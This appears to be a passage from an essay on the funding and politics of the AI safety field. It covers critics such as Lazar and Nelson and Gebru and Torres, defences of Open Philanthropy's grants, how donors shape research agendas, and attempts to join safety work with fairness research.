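Lazar and Nelson (2023), in *AI safety on whose terms?*, observed that large companies claimed to be investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing systems. They argued that the technical safety agenda was inadequate, and that only a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies AI together with the people and institutions around it, could limit present and future dangers. Governance research partly answers this complaint because it studies institutions. It doesn't answer their charge, quoted by Campos and Schiff, that AI safety is a "near-monoculture", because a political scientist and a programmer who meet through the same forums and apply to the same foundation may still share most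 of their assumptions.

In 2024, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres traced the ambition to build AGI to a group of ideologies, including transhumanism and effective altruism, which they connected to the twentieth-century eugenics movement. They also argued that nobody can test a system for safety without being able to say what it is for, so engineers should build systems for defined tasks instead of one meant to do everything. This is a direct objection to FLI's 2018 call, in which FLI asked how to make AGI safe and which institutions it would require. A researcher who thought that no one should try to build AGI had less reason to apply.

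The connection to eugenics is the weaker part of their argument, because a movement's origins don't show whether its present claims are true. The argument about testing doesn't depend on that connection.

Critics disagree about whether a broader definition of safety would help. In November 2023 Kamala Harris, then US vice president, said that policymakers should address threats to individuals and communities as well as to humanity. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, objected that her speech still tied policy to the idea of "safe AI". The investor Mike Solana, by contrast, complained in Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* that broadening the term confuses the survival of civilisation with the question of whom an image generator depicts.

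In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Muehlhauser defends the donors, writing that many people misunderstood what Open Philanthropy's team funded and why. He was addressing rationalists and effective altruists, not academic critics, but part of his argument applies to both. He credits most concrete progress to dozens of people who worked behind the scenes for years, and his examples include government AI safety institutes, the EU's draft code of practice for general-purpose AI and export controls on chips. A field that produced only speculation could not have contributed to these practical policies. His examples are weaker evidence about whether other donors would have paid for different policies.

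Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supplies most of Open Philanthropy's money, was defending a different decision, a $30 million grant to OpenAI. As Campos and Schiff summarise his argument, OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, and the grant may have given the foundation more say over safety. This defence is reasonable, but it also implies that a donor can buy influence.

The evidence from Georgetown is more favorable to the donors. Open Philanthropy gave its largest governance award to a center where, according to the reader who corrected Clarke, very few people shared the foundation's longtermist motives, which suggests that it wasn't looking only for agreement.

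Donors can shape a field without telling anyone what to write. If a foundation supported only the five scholars out of twenty who study AGI, then ten years later those five might have students, posts and conferences, while the other fifteen had moved on to something else. Each of the five could still truthfully say that nobody influenced their research. Dafoe chose his questions before FLI funded him, so FLI did not dictate them, but it helped decide that they would have a research programme. Open Philanthropy had more influence of this kind because it gave more and kept giving. It also supplied the definition of AI governance that Clarke used in his map of the field.

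Some researchers have tried to bring the groups together. In November 2023 Lazar helped organise a workshop at Stanford where AI safety researchers met specialists in fairness and accountability, according to Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024). *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* describes considerable overlap in what the two groups want from AI and suggests research that would serve both. According to Campos and Schiff, Charlotte Stix and Maas proposed in 2021 that the two groups study together which policy tools would achieve changes both support. Independent audits are an obvious candidate, since an auditor with access to a company's system can look for discrimination and dangerous capabilities in the same audit.
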